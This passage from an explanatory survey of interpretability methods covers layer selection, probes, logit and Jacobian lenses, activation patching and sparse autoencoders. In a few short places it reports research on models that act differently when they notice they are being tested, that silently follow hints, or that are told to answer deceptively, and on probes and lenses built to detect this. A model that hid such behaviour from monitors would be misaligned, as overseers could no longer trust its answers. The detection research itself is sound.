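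Skean and colleagues used vision models to separate the effect of the kind of data from that of the training objective. In AIM, an autoregressive model that predicts each image patch from the earlier ones, entropy dipped in the middle layers, and accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, peaked there. In four other vision transformers, trained on labels (ViT), masked patches (BEiT and MAE) or altered views of the same image (DINOv2), accuracy improved all the way to the last layer. Skean and colleagues conclude that autoregression causes the compression in the middle layers.

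This explains the difference between AIM and the other vision models, but it can't be the whole reason middle layers do well. BERT's entropy stays high throughout and Mamba's curve is fairly flat, yet both have intermediate layers that beat the last. BEiT's objective is much like BERT's, but BEiT's last layer is its best. *Reading Between the Layers* (2026) cites Perception Encoder, a 2025 vision model whose strongest embeddings lie at intermediate depth. Compression seems to be one of several ways a model can develop a good middle layer.

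### When the last layer is the right one

If the last layer does badly because it specialises in the pretraining objective, it should do well when that objective resembles the new task. Models trained to produce embeddings test this directly, and most of the evidence fits. MiniLM, a small model, was trained to place similar sentences close together using the average of its last-layer vectors. *Exact Degeneracy Under Balanced k-Shot Sampling* (2026) reports that MiniLM's accuracy on banking queries rose at every layer, with a large jump at the last. *Principles of Concept Representation in Sentence Encoders* (2026) found that the last of 12 layers did far better than layers 5 to 7 in models already fine-tuned for sentences. Further fine-tuning made the earlier layers worse at finding equivalent concepts, so a method that combined layers gained nothing useful from them.

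There are exceptions even among embedding models. *Your Embedding Model is SMARTer Than You Think* (2026) always takes the summary vector from the last layer but varies which layer supplies the token vectors. On a set of document-search tasks, jina-embeddings-v4 did best with its last layer, by more than 2.5 points. Two Qwen3-VL-Embedding models peaked earlier, at layer 20 of 28 and layer 28 of 36. But on a larger set of 24 tasks, the smaller Qwen model scored 80.16 with layer 20 and 80.10 with its last layer, a difference too small to justify searching for the best layer.

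### Combining layers of a frozen model

If layers hold different information, a classifier can use several of them at once. Evci, Dumoulin and colleagues (2022), in *Head2Toe*, gave a mathematical reason to expect this to work. Suppose fine-tuning changes each weight $w_{ij}$, which connects unit $i$ to unit $j$, by a small amount $\Delta w_{ij}$. To first order, the output then changes by

$$\Delta F \approx \sum_i c_i h_i, \qquad c_i = \sum_j g_j\,\Delta w_{ij},$$

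where $h_i$ is the activation of unit $i$ and $g_j$ is the derivative of the output with respect to the input of unit $j$. This change is a weighted sum of activations from all over the network, which is what a linear classifier on all the layers would compute. The approximation needs the changes in the weights to be small. It also needs each $c_i$ to stay roughly constant, although the derivatives depend on the input.

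Head2Toe shrinks the activations of every layer by averaging neighbouring values and scales each layer's result to the same norm. It then trains a linear classifier on all the resulting features with a group lasso penalty, $\sum_i \sqrt{\sum_j w_{ij}^2}$, where $w_{ij}$ is now the classifier's weight from feature $i$ to class $j$. The penalty pushes all the weights of an unhelpful feature towards zero together. Head2Toe keeps the features with the largest remaining weights, often a few thousand out of more than a million, and trains a new classifier on those.

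Evci and colleagues tested Head2Toe on 19 image tasks with 1,000 training examples each, using ResNet-50, a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet. A linear classifier on the last layer averaged 57.0% accuracy and full fine-tuning 63.6%. Head2Toe averaged 65.8% with about 0.5% of fine-tuning's training compute, although the researchers tried 24 combinations of settings per task for Head2Toe and four for fine-tuning. Most of the gain over the last layer came from using all the layers, since a classifier that used every feature with an ordinary regularization penalty scored 64.6%.

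Dukler, Achille and colleagues (2023), in *Your representations are in the network*, kept to one layer but read it more carefully. Their method, InCA, attaches a small attention module to each of 13 places in a vision transformer, ViT-L/16. A learned query in each module looks over all the tokens at that place, and a linear classifier reads the result. The modules never feed back into the model, so one can train all of them at once without sending error signals through it, and then keep the best. The average test errors on 11 datasets show how much came from each change:

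| Classifier | On the last layer | On the best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 21.9% | 17.2% |
| InCA module | 11.5% | 9.8% |

Full fine-tuning had an error of 10.0% and LoRA 11.3%. Replacing the linear classifier removed 10.4 points of error at the last layer, and moving to the best layer removed another 1.7 on average. The gain from changing layers varied widely between datasets. It cut the error from 21.9% to 15.6% on aircraft models but made no difference on indoor scenes.

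Ciernik and colleagues combined attention with the use of several layers. From each layer of a vision transformer, they take the CLS vector and the average of the patch vectors, which makes 24 vectors for a 12-layer model. A learned query assigns weights to these vectors, and a linear classifier takes their weighted combination as input. The weights can differ from one image to the next, unlike fixed layer weights. The researchers tested nine models from three families on 20 datasets, with one run per setting. Their method gained an average of 5.54 percentage points over a linear classifier on the last CLS vector.

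A linear classifier on all the same vectors joined together gained about 3.8 points, averaged over the datasets, but lost accuracy on four of them. The attention classifier gained only about 1.8 points when restricted to the last layer's two vectors, which favours using intermediate layers. However, an attention classifier that read every patch of the last layer gained about 5.3 points and beat the fusion method on six datasets, including street numbers, car models and aircraft. Much of the information missing from the last CLS vector is therefore still available in the last layer's other tokens. The fusion method was more consistent, with an average rank of 1.45 against 2.75, and Ciernik and colleagues got still better results in first experiments that combined the two.

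### Selecting layers with LOES

Batra, Gumber and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations*, published at the machine-learning conference ICML, select three or four layers instead of weighting all of them. Their method is called Layer-wise Optimal Embedding Selection, or LOES. On a fifth of the training data, it predicts the labels from each layer by ridge regression, a form of linear regression with a closed-form solution, and starts with the layer that has the best combination of low error and evenly spread activations. For every remaining layer, it removes whatever the selected layers can already predict linearly, and checks how well the rest explains the remaining error. It then adds the layer with the lowest value of

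$$\mathrm{Loss} + \alpha(1 - \mathrm{Iso}) + \gamma\,\mathrm{Red} - \eta\,\mathrm{Tri}.$$

Iso is high when the activations vary about equally in all directions, Red measures overlap with the layers already selected, and Tri is the average area of triangles whose corners are the centres of three classes. Once the method has selected enough layers, a linear classifier takes their concatenated activations as input.

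With a frozen DINOv2, LOES identified car models with 60.1% accuracy, compared with 49.4% for the last layer, 50.1% for the last three layers joined together, and 49.6% for a learned weighting of all layers. When the whole network was fine-tuned, the last layer reached 76.8% and LOES, with an added penalty that keeps the activations spread out, reached 82.7%, so its lead over the last layer was roughly halved. On a speech model, LOES chose the first four layers to detect faked voices and raised accuracy from 90.9% to 98.8%. To recognize emotions in speech, it chose layers 5 to 8 and raised accuracy from 37.8% to 69.1%.

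LOES's choices also fit the findings on multilingual models. For voice-assistant requests in many languages, it always chose layer 6 of a 22-layer model as well as the last layer. Compared with joining the last three layers, LOES scored 2 to 3 points higher in English, German and French, 6.5 points higher in Hindi and 10.9 points higher in Urdu.

Some of these gains may come from faster training. Batra and colleagues trained every classifier for 15 epochs at a single learning rate, and a classifier can learn faster at the same rate if its input is wider or has larger activations. On one dataset of user intents, no method in their main text comparison scored above 18%, which suggests that the classifiers were far from fully trained. With a tuned learning rate, classifiers that use the last layer might close some of the gap, much as plain LoRA did in the audit by Lee and colleagues.

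### Does the layer that separates the classes serve the task best?

All these methods start from layers on which the classes are easy to tell apart. Xie, Qiu and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden State Variability of Pretrained Language Models Can Guide Computation Reduction*, measured this separation directly, without training a classifier. For each layer they computed

$$\nu = \frac{1}{C}\,\mathrm{trace}\!\left(\Sigma_w \Sigma_b^{\dagger}\right),$$

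where $C$ is the number of classes, $\Sigma_w$ is the variation within classes, $\Sigma_b$ is the variation between class averages and $\dagger$ marks a pseudo-inverse, which plays the part of division. In one dimension, suppose two classes each have a variance of 1 and their averages are 0 and 4. The averages lie 2 away from their midpoint, so $\Sigma_b = 4$ and $\nu = 0.125$. If the averages are 0 and 2 instead, $\Sigma_b = 1$ and $\nu = 0.5$. Low values mean good separation.

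In RoBERTa-large, a relative of BERT with 24 layers, $\nu$ was lowest between layers 13 and 18 on all six language tasks tested. It explained up to 97% of the variation between layers in how well a classifier on the frozen layer performed. So here, how well a layer separates the classes is a good guide to which single layer to read if the model stays frozen. The measure needs thousands of examples to be reliable, though, and it would miss classes arranged as concentric rings, which don't overlap but can't be separated by a linear boundary.

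The inference failed once Xie and colleagues tuned some of the layers. When they tuned the layers up to the best-separating one, placing the classifier at the top of the network was consistently better than placing it at that layer on all six tasks, even though the layers in between stayed frozen. When they fine-tuned the whole model, the best separation moved to the higher layers. The measure still helped somewhat in deciding which layers to tune on a small budget, but it gave only a small improvement over tuning around the middle layer on the two tasks where they compared them.

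A separation score can also mislead when used to compare different models. *Exact Degeneracy Under Balanced k-Shot Sampling* compares the similarity of texts within a class with the similarity across classes. This margin followed accuracy almost exactly across MiniLM's layers, but of the three models compared, MiniLM had the largest margin and the lowest accuracy.

Scores for single layers are also an uncertain guide to which layers work well together. Batra and colleagues tested several ways to pick layers from ModernBERT, a 22-layer successor to BERT, on two datasets of requests to voice assistants:

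| Layers used | MTOP | MASSIVE Scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 78.1% | 62.8% |
| Last four | 79.2% | 63.4% |
| Four chosen by curvature | 76.7% | 61.4% |
| Four chosen by entropy | 91.9% | 74.6% |
| Four with the best single scores, after 1 epoch | 91.1% | 76.8% |
| Four with the best single scores, after 5 epochs | 94.6% | 78.8% |
| Four at random | 93.9% | 77.5% |
| Four chosen by LOES | 94.5% | 78.5% |

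Curvature was among the measures that tracked performance closely across Pythia's layers, but here, choosing layers by curvature gave worse results than using the last layer alone. On BERT-large, curvature did better on average than entropy. Neither curvature nor entropy works as a general rule for choosing layers.

The random choice came within about a point of LOES on both datasets. Random sets of three and five layers scored 88.6% and 93.2% on MTOP, so the result probably depends a good deal on which layers are drawn, and LOES would at least protect against a bad draw. LOES also takes only about 5 seconds to choose layers, compared with 14 minutes for the five-epoch search. Still, nearly all the improvement over the last layer came from using several layers spread through the network. A classifier that learned to combine all 22 layers also scored 93.9% on MTOP. As with Head2Toe, selection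 added little to the benefit of having more layers available.

Adding an intermediate layer tends to help more when the new task is further from the pretraining data. Evci and colleagues estimated closeness as the accuracy of a linear classifier on the pretrained last layer minus the accuracy of a network trained from scratch on the new task. This estimate had a rank correlation of −0.75 with the gain from adding the best intermediate layer. They also combined the last layers of two separately trained networks, which provides as many features as adding an intermediate layer from the same network. This scored about one point lower, so having more features explains only part of the gain.

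Later results fit this pattern. The fusion method of Ciernik and colleagues gained 0.04 points on STL-10, a set of everyday photographs, and 27 points on images of street numbers. With DeiT, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, LOES raised accuracy in identifying car models from 38.9% to 58.0% but lost 0.2 points on Mini-ImageNet, whose pictures come from ImageNet.

One therefore has to choose layers using data from the new task. When Evci and colleagues reused the features selected for one task on another, accuracy usually fell, and no task's features were best for all the others. Even with the right data, selection can only find the best features the model already has. One of their 19 tasks was to report the position of a simple shape in a computer-generated image, which is very different from recognising objects in photographs. A linear classifier on the last layer scored 40.4% and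 Head2Toe scored 64.9%, while a network trained from scratch on the same 1,000 images scored 87.9% and full fine-tuning scored 94.8%.

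## How do researchers read a layer and check that the model uses what they read?

An engineer who sorts support tickets with a frozen model only needs a layer from which a classifier can read the topic, whether or not the model itself uses that information. Anyone who wants to train that layer or edit its activations also needs to know whether the model uses the information, because changing information the model doesn't use won't change its output. Researchers can see what a layer contains with probes and lenses, but they have to change an activation and measure the effect on the output to find out what the model uses.

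### Probes and control tasks

Researchers train a classifier, called a probe, to predict a property from one layer's activations, then score it on new inputs. A high score shows that a probe can recover the property from that layer. But if the layer preserves the input, a large enough probe with enough data can learn to compute almost any property of the input, so its high score is weak evidence about the model.

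Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check whether a probe's accuracy reflects information in the layer or what the probe itself has memorised. They probed for parts of speech, with 45 possible tags, in ELMo, an early language model with recurrent layers. For the control task, they assigned each distinct word a fixed, random tag, so "dog" might always count as an adverb. A probe can get these tags right only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

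| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are equally accurate on real tags, but the one with 1,000 hidden units memorises so well that its accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the hidden layer reduced this problem, but dropout, the most common way to regularise such probes, did not do so consistently.

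The check can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes scored higher on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but their selectivity was lower on the first (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which helps a probe memorise. Low selectivity can therefore come from the layer as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises a related objection. A prompt-based probe that had looked the most selective in other tests scored 74.5% on random tags, which would have made it the least selective.

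A control task works best when it targets the shortcut a probe is most likely to use. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which activations from a written-out chain of reasoning will help the model recover the answer when copied into another run. Activations from early in the chain help more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The paper therefore trains control probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers beat their controls, with an average AUROC lead of 0.28 on a LLaMA model and 0.26 on a Qwen model. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

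### Reading activations as words

Each probe tests for one property that a researcher has thought of beforehand. Lenses instead turn an activation into a ranked list of words. The simplest is the logit lens, which applies the model's own unembedding matrix $W_U$ to an intermediate state $h_\ell$, as if the remaining layers did not exist:

$$\mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)).$$

The logit lens needs no training and often works in late layers, because each layer only adds to the residual stream. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) recounts how the logit lens has been used to show that false examples in a prompt disrupt a model's predictions only after a critical layer. But the method relies on every layer using the same coordinates as the final layer, and the match is worse for layers further from the final one. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs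 Through Lenses* (2026) cites earlier findings that the logit lens is biased towards certain tokens, is unreliable in early layers, and fails entirely on some models, such as BLOOM and OPT.

The tuned lens corrects for the change in coordinates. For each layer, researchers train a matrix $A_\ell$ and an offset $b_\ell$ so that the readout from $A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell$ matches the model's final output as closely as possible. This training makes the lens good at predicting the output but poor at showing the intermediate steps. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) compared the lenses on a prompt that leads to the answer "red", with the planet Mars as an intermediate step. The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way through the model onwards. In the earliest layers, its advantage over the logit lens came almost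 entirely from the offset, which is the same for every input.

Gurnee and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, designed the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to recover the steps in between. Suppose one changes the activation $h_{\ell,t}$ at position $t$ very slightly. The final state will change at the same position and at later ones, and a matrix of derivatives called the Jacobian describes this change to first order. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the Jacobian over positions and 1,000 prompts and put the result in front of the unembedding:

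$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,t' \ge t,\,\mathrm{prompt}}\!\left[\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)).$$

A model with two dimensions shows what $J_\ell$ adds. Say the model represents "spider" at layer $\ell$ as $(3, 0)$, but the unembedding reads "spider" from the second coordinate. The logit lens then gives "spider" a score of 0. If later layers typically add one unit to the second coordinate for each unit in the first, then, leaving out normalisation,

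$$J_\ell h_\ell = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}3\\0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}3\\3\end{pmatrix},$$

and the score rises to 3. Setting $J_\ell$ to the identity matrix gives back the logit lens.

*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) gives an example from Qwen3.6-27B in which the J-lens ranked "football" and "soccer" highest at layer 42, at the word "sphere" in a text about the thud of a boot. The logit lens returned fragments such as an opening bracket. Gurnee and colleagues tested the lenses on six sets of prompts with a known but unstated intermediate step. The J-lens recovered that step best on all six, although its lead over the logit lens was modest on two. On the Mars prompt, the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red".

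*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, written by an outside researcher at Anthropic's invitation, suggests why the tuned lens failed. Training a map to match the output encourages it to include anything later layers are likely to compute. A derivative measures the effect of an infinitesimal change, which is too small to trigger that further computation, so a readout based on derivatives stays closer to what the activation already contains. The reviewer's team replicated findings on Qwen 3.6 27B with only 25 prompts. Even for a 397-billion-parameter model, four prompts took about an hour on eight H200 GPUs.

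### The J-space

The J-lens assigns each token in the vocabulary a direction at each layer, given by the token's row of $W_U J_\ell$. There are more tokens than dimensions, so combinations of these directions could reproduce almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of sums of only a few directions, usually no more than 25, with nonnegative weights. The part of an activation in the J-space accounted for at most 10% of the variance. Ostrow and colleagues prove that a direction the lens selects can explain an arbitrarily small or large share of the variance, because the lens selects directions by their later effects, not by their size.

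The J-space is small, but it had a large effect on reasoning. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8, and the J-lens shows "spider" in intermediate layers. Gurnee and colleagues swapped the activation's values along the "spider" and "ant" directions and left the rest of the activation unchanged. The answer changed to 6. On 50 similar prompts, the swap produced the matching new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

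Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers directly, to test whether the "spider" direction contained some of the direction for "8". If this overlap explained the result, both swaps should have worked at the same depth, but swapping the intermediate step took effect about 17% earlier.

They also estimated each intermediate concept's direction without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that imply the concept. They then split this direction into a J-space part and a remainder. On 90 prompts, swapping the J-space part changed the answer as intended 61% of the time, and swapping the remainder, which carried most of the variance, did so 28% of the time. That second rate fell to 6% when they held the concept's J-space values fixed, so the remainder's effect came mostly from later layers rebuilding the concept in the J-space.

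Removing the ten strongest J-lens directions at each position across a wide band of layers cut accuracy on two-step questions to near zero, but hardly affected multiple-choice exams or sentiment classification. Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the "global workspace" in one neuroscientific theory of conscious access. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, adds that this work does not show whether Claude is conscious.

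The lens can only name concepts whose name is a single token, and its readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the model. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether those layers lack such content or the lens fails to read it. Averaging over contexts also hides effects that vary between them. If a direction raises the score of "yes" by 1 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 1 in the other half, its average effect is zero. Ostrow and colleagues show that the lens favours directions whose effects grow across layers, stay steady across positions and are similar in different contexts.

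The J-lens has had mixed results as a detector so far. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used it to predict when a specially trained model would emit a marker showing that it had noticed it was being tested. The median AUC across four benchmarks, on the same scale as AUROC, was 0.531 with Anthropic's word list and 0.717 with a longer one. In a comment on the review of Anthropic's paper, a reader reports a preregistered test on Qwen2.5-7B of whether the lens could detect that the model had silently followed a hint. The lens scored 0.746 and a simple method based on word counts in the text scored 0.690, a difference smaller than the margin set beforehand. The reviewer considers the J-lens clearly useful for suggesting hypotheses and less so for confirming them.

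### Ablation and activation patching

The swaps above are causal tests, since they change an activation and let the rest of the model run. In ablation, the simplest such test, researchers replace a component's output with zero or with its average over many inputs, then measure how much worse the model performs. The average is often safer, because zero may be a value that later layers never received in training.

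Researchers can also ablate a property instead of a component. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) erases a property such as part of speech from a language model's representation, passes what remains to the layer that predicts words, and measures how the predictions change. It found that a property can be easy to probe without mattering for the model's main task.

Activation patching makes the test more specific by replacing an activation with one from a different input. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, applied it to a 12-layer vision transformer that they had fine-tuned to count simple shapes. They ran the model on an image containing objects A and B and saved the activations. Then they ran it on a matching image containing only A, replaced one token's activation at one layer with the saved one, and let the remaining layers run. If the score for "2" rises above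 the score for "1", the patched activation carries something that affects the count.

Patching in the token for B changed the answer from 1 to 2 only in early layers. In the middle layers, patching the token for A did the same, although A was identical in both images. By then, A's token must have carried some information about the rest of the image. Huang and Chang also trained linear probes to read the total count from each token, and the probes and the patches disagreed:

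| Token | Middle layers | Final layers |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Probe is weak, patch changes the count | Probe is above 90%, patch has no effect |
| CLS (the summary token) | Probe is above 90%, patch has no effect | Patch changes the count |

They found the same pattern across 20 pairs of images.

### Information that a model holds but does not use

The architecture explains part of this disagreement. The model's answer comes from the CLS token, so information in an object token can affect the answer only if a later attention block moves that information to the CLS token. After the last such block, an object token could hold a perfect count without affecting the answer. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that patching the CLS token in the middle layers matters less because later blocks are still writing to it.

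Patching transfers the whole activation vector, so it can also reveal effects of information that no linear probe can read. But it doesn't show what that information is. In one image with three objects, patching in a single object's token raised the count from 1 to 2 but never to 3, so the token evidently didn't carry the exact total.

Language models show similar gaps between what a probe reads and what the model uses. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for truth in Google's open model Gemma-2-9B while the model was instructed to answer deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into features, then ranked the features twice, once by their weight in the probe and once by how strongly the model's choice between "True" and "False" responded to them. The top 16 features in each ranking had only 2 in common.

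Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed 13% of the answers. Removing 16 that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. Removing 54 of the shared features changed 27%. The difference was smaller when Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other half, at 12.2% for shared features and 8.5% for probe-only ones. The comparison also favored the shared features, because they were chosen partly for their influence on the answer. Still, a feature's weight in the probe was a poor guide to its effect on the model.

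Models also differ in how much they use the information that researchers can read from their layers. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tested whether relations such as the one between a category and its members were linearly readable, and whether the directions it found could control the model's predictions. Two Llama models scored fairly high on both tests. In Qwen3 14B, the relations were often readable, but the directions had only weak control over predictions.

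A model may still use information even if an intervention on it has no effect. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model then named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language. But it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage, although the J-lens showed "Spanish" during that task too. The model must have also represented the language somewhere else. A lens can also miss information that the model is using. When the model continued text with a fixed line width, it broke lines at about the right place, but number words appeared in the J-lens only when it had to state the line length.

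Anyone who edits an activation should therefore test the edit on the task they want to change. In the Spanish example, an edit that passed a test on naming the language would not have changed the language the model writes in.

### Path patching and hidden backups

Patching an attention head changes every component that depends on it, directly or indirectly. Path patching tests a single connection, such as that from head A to a later head B. It works because, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods, the residual stream is a sum of the outputs of all earlier components. If A's output is $a$ in the current run and $a'$ in the other one, the input to B becomes

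$$h_B + (a' - a).$$

All other components between A and B keep their original activations. B computes a new output from the altered input, and the rest of the model runs from there. If the answer changes, A affects it through B. The test takes a lot of compute because it needs a run for every pair. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 heads, but about 508,000 pairs in which one head is in an earlier layer than the other.

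Holding some components' activations fixed also keeps them from compensating for an ablated component, which can hide its contribution. Suppose head A adds 4 to the score of the right answer, and head B adds $\max(0, 4 - a)$, where $a$ is what A has added. B normally adds nothing, and the total is 4. If A is removed, B adds 4 and the total is still 4. Removing only B also leaves 4. Judged by its own ablation alone, either head looks useless, yet removing both brings the total to 0. Removing A while holding B at its original value of 0 also brings the total to 0, and this drop of 4 is A's direct contribution.

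Real models contain heads like B. In 2022, Wang and colleagues removed the heads in GPT-2 small that copy a name into the answer, and found that other heads took over much of the copying. Later layers did similar rebuilding in the Claude result above, where an effect fell from 28% to 6% once the J-space values were fixed. The right measurement depends on the purpose. For someone who plans to delete head A permanently, ordinary ablation correctly predicts that the model will keep its score. Someone who wants to know which head produces the answer now, and so where to train or edit, needs the direct contribution.

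A large effect can also mislead, because the change may simply have damaged the model. Tiwari and colleagues guarded against this by checking that every answer was still "True" or "False". Removing the shared features took away only 5.7% of the activation's length on average.

### Attribution patching

Activation patching needs a separate run for each component. In a model with 32 layers and 16,384 MLP neurons per layer, testing every neuron at a single position would take 524,288 runs. Attribution patching estimates every component's effect at once.

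Let $m$ be the quantity of interest, such as the score of the right answer minus the score of a wrong one, and treat it as a function of one component's activation $a$. Patching replaces $a$ with $a'$. A Taylor expansion around $a$ gives

$$m(a') = m(a) + (a' - a)\cdot\nabla_a m(a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(a' - a)^\top H (a' - a) + \dots,$$

where $\nabla_a m$ is the gradient and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. If one keeps only the first-order term, the effect of the patch is approximately

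$$m(a') - m(a) \approx (a' - a)\cdot\nabla_a m(a),$$

the activation difference times the gradient. One forward pass on each input supplies $a$ and $a'$ for every component, and one backward pass supplies every gradient. Three passes therefore replace more than half a million. The J-lens also relies on first-order derivatives, but averages them over many prompts, while attribution patching uses the derivative for the prompt being tested.

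The estimate is exact for straight lines and can fail badly elsewhere. Take a model with two units and

$$m = 2u_1 + 4\max(0,\, u_2 - 3).$$

In the run to be patched, the units are $(1, 1)$ and $m = 2$. In the other run, they are $(3, 5)$.

| Patched unit | Difference | Gradient | Estimated effect | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $u_1$ | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| $u_2$ | 4 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

The estimate misses the more important unit because $u_2$ starts below its threshold, where small changes do nothing. Patching in the opposite direction overstates the effect. At $u_2 = 5$ the gradient is 4, so the estimate for lowering $u_2$ to 1 is $-16$, while the true effect is $-8$. Attention can cause the same problem, since small changes barely affect a head that already gives nearly all its weight to one token.

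Averaging the gradient over several points between the two activations improves the estimate. As $u_2$ rises from 1 to 5, the gradient is 0 for the first half of the way and 4 for the second. The average is 2, and multiplying it by the difference of 4 gives the correct effect of 8. Each added point requires extra passes, though usually far fewer than patching every component. Researchers can also use the single-gradient estimate to choose which components to patch. They should include some with low estimates, because choosing only those with high estimates would have missed $u_2$.

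| Method | Question it answers | Cost | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe with a control task | Can a simple classifier read this property here? | Labelled examples and a small classifier per layer | Finds information that the model does not use |
| Logit lens | Which words does this state already favour? | One matrix multiplication per readout | Noise in early layers |
| Tuned lens | What output can one predict from this state? | Training one map per layer | Skips the steps in between |
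| J-lens | Which words does this state tend to make the model say, now or later? | Many backward passes once, then cheap readouts | Misses concepts without a one-token name and effects that depend on context |
| Ablation | Does the output get worse without this component? | One run per component | Other components compensate, or the change damages the model |
| Activation patching | Does this activation carry what makes two inputs differ in their output? | One run per component and position | Shows where the information is, but not what it is |
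| Path patching | Does A affect the output through B? | One run per pair of components | Misses effects that take other routes |
| Attribution patching | Which components would probably matter if patched? | Two forward passes and one backward pass for all components | Fails where the response is flat or curved |

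## Should a layer be read in neurons or in learned features?

Attribution patching can rank every neuron in a model by its effect, but it can rank other units just as easily, so one must first choose the units. Suppose a company wants its support assistant to stop bringing up refunds without changing its other behavior. The company needs a unit that carries the concept of refunds and little else. If the unit also carries exchange rates, changing it will alter what the assistant writes about currencies. The main candidates are the model's own neurons and the features researchers extract by training a second network on its activations.

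### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

A neuron is more likely to represent a concept than a coordinate of the residual stream is. The residual stream can be rotated freely, but the nonlinearity in an MLP block acts on each neuron separately, so rotating the neurons would change what the model computes. Many neurons still seem to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to unrelated inputs. One well-known neuron in an image model fired for both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

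The usual explanation is superposition. A network can represent more features than it has neurons if the features' directions are nearly at right angles to each other, at the cost of some interference. This works well when features are sparse, meaning that only a few are present at a time. Take two neurons and three features, with directions 120° apart:

$$d_1 = (1,\,0), \qquad d_2 = (-0.5,\,0.87), \qquad d_3 = (-0.5,\,-0.87).$$

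If only the second feature is present, with strength 2, the activation is $(-1, 1.73)$. Projecting it onto the three directions gives −1, 2 and −1, and setting the negative numbers to zero leaves only the second feature, at its correct strength. If the first two features are both present with strength 1, the activation is $(0.5, 0.87)$ and the projections are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, which identifies the right two features but at half their strength. The first neuron responds to all three features, so editing that neuron alone disturbs all of them.

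A polysemantic neuron doesn't prove superposition, though. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three other ways polysemanticity can arise. Two features at right angles may lie diagonally across two neurons, so that both neurons respond to both features even though each feature could have its own neuron. A model may also represent features nonlinearly, or compose its representations without having separate features at all. In the diagonal case, a rotation separates the two features completely, so either can be edited without changing the other, but no rotation can do this for three features superposed in two dimensions.

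### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, tries to recover such directions from unlabelled activations. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, write it as an encoder that turns an activation $x$ into a much longer vector $z$, and a decoder that rebuilds $x$ from $z$:

$$z = \sigma(xW_{\mathrm{enc}} + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = zW_{\mathrm{dec}} + b_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

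Each entry of $z$ measures how active one feature is, and the matching row of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is that feature's direction. In Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models, $\sigma$ keeps a number if it reaches a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. Training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_0,$$

where $\lVert z\rVert_0$ is the number of active features and $\lambda$ sets the price of each one.

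Suppose an SAE has learned the three directions in the example above, with no offsets and a threshold of 0.3. It reconstructs $(-1, 1.73)$ exactly from one feature, so the loss is $\lambda$. For $(0.5, 0.87)$, it activates two features at 0.5 each, which gives $(0.25, 0.43)$ and a loss of $0.25 + 2\lambda$. Real SAEs also have reconstruction error. The SAEs Jørgensen and Hansen used have about 131,000 features each, and even that many may not cover every concept in the layer.

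Training doesn't attach meanings to the features. Usually a language model labels them afterwards by looking at texts on which they are active. To edit the concept behind feature $f$, one sets its activation to a chosen value $\alpha$, decodes, and adds back whatever the SAE had failed to rebuild. Because the decoder is linear, everything else cancels and the edited activation is

$$x + (\alpha - z_f)\,d_f,$$

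where $d_f$ is the feature's direction. This is the same operation as adding a formality vector. What the SAE contributes is the choice of direction, so the natural test is whether its directions are better than ones that take less work to find.

### Harmful requests and a simple probe

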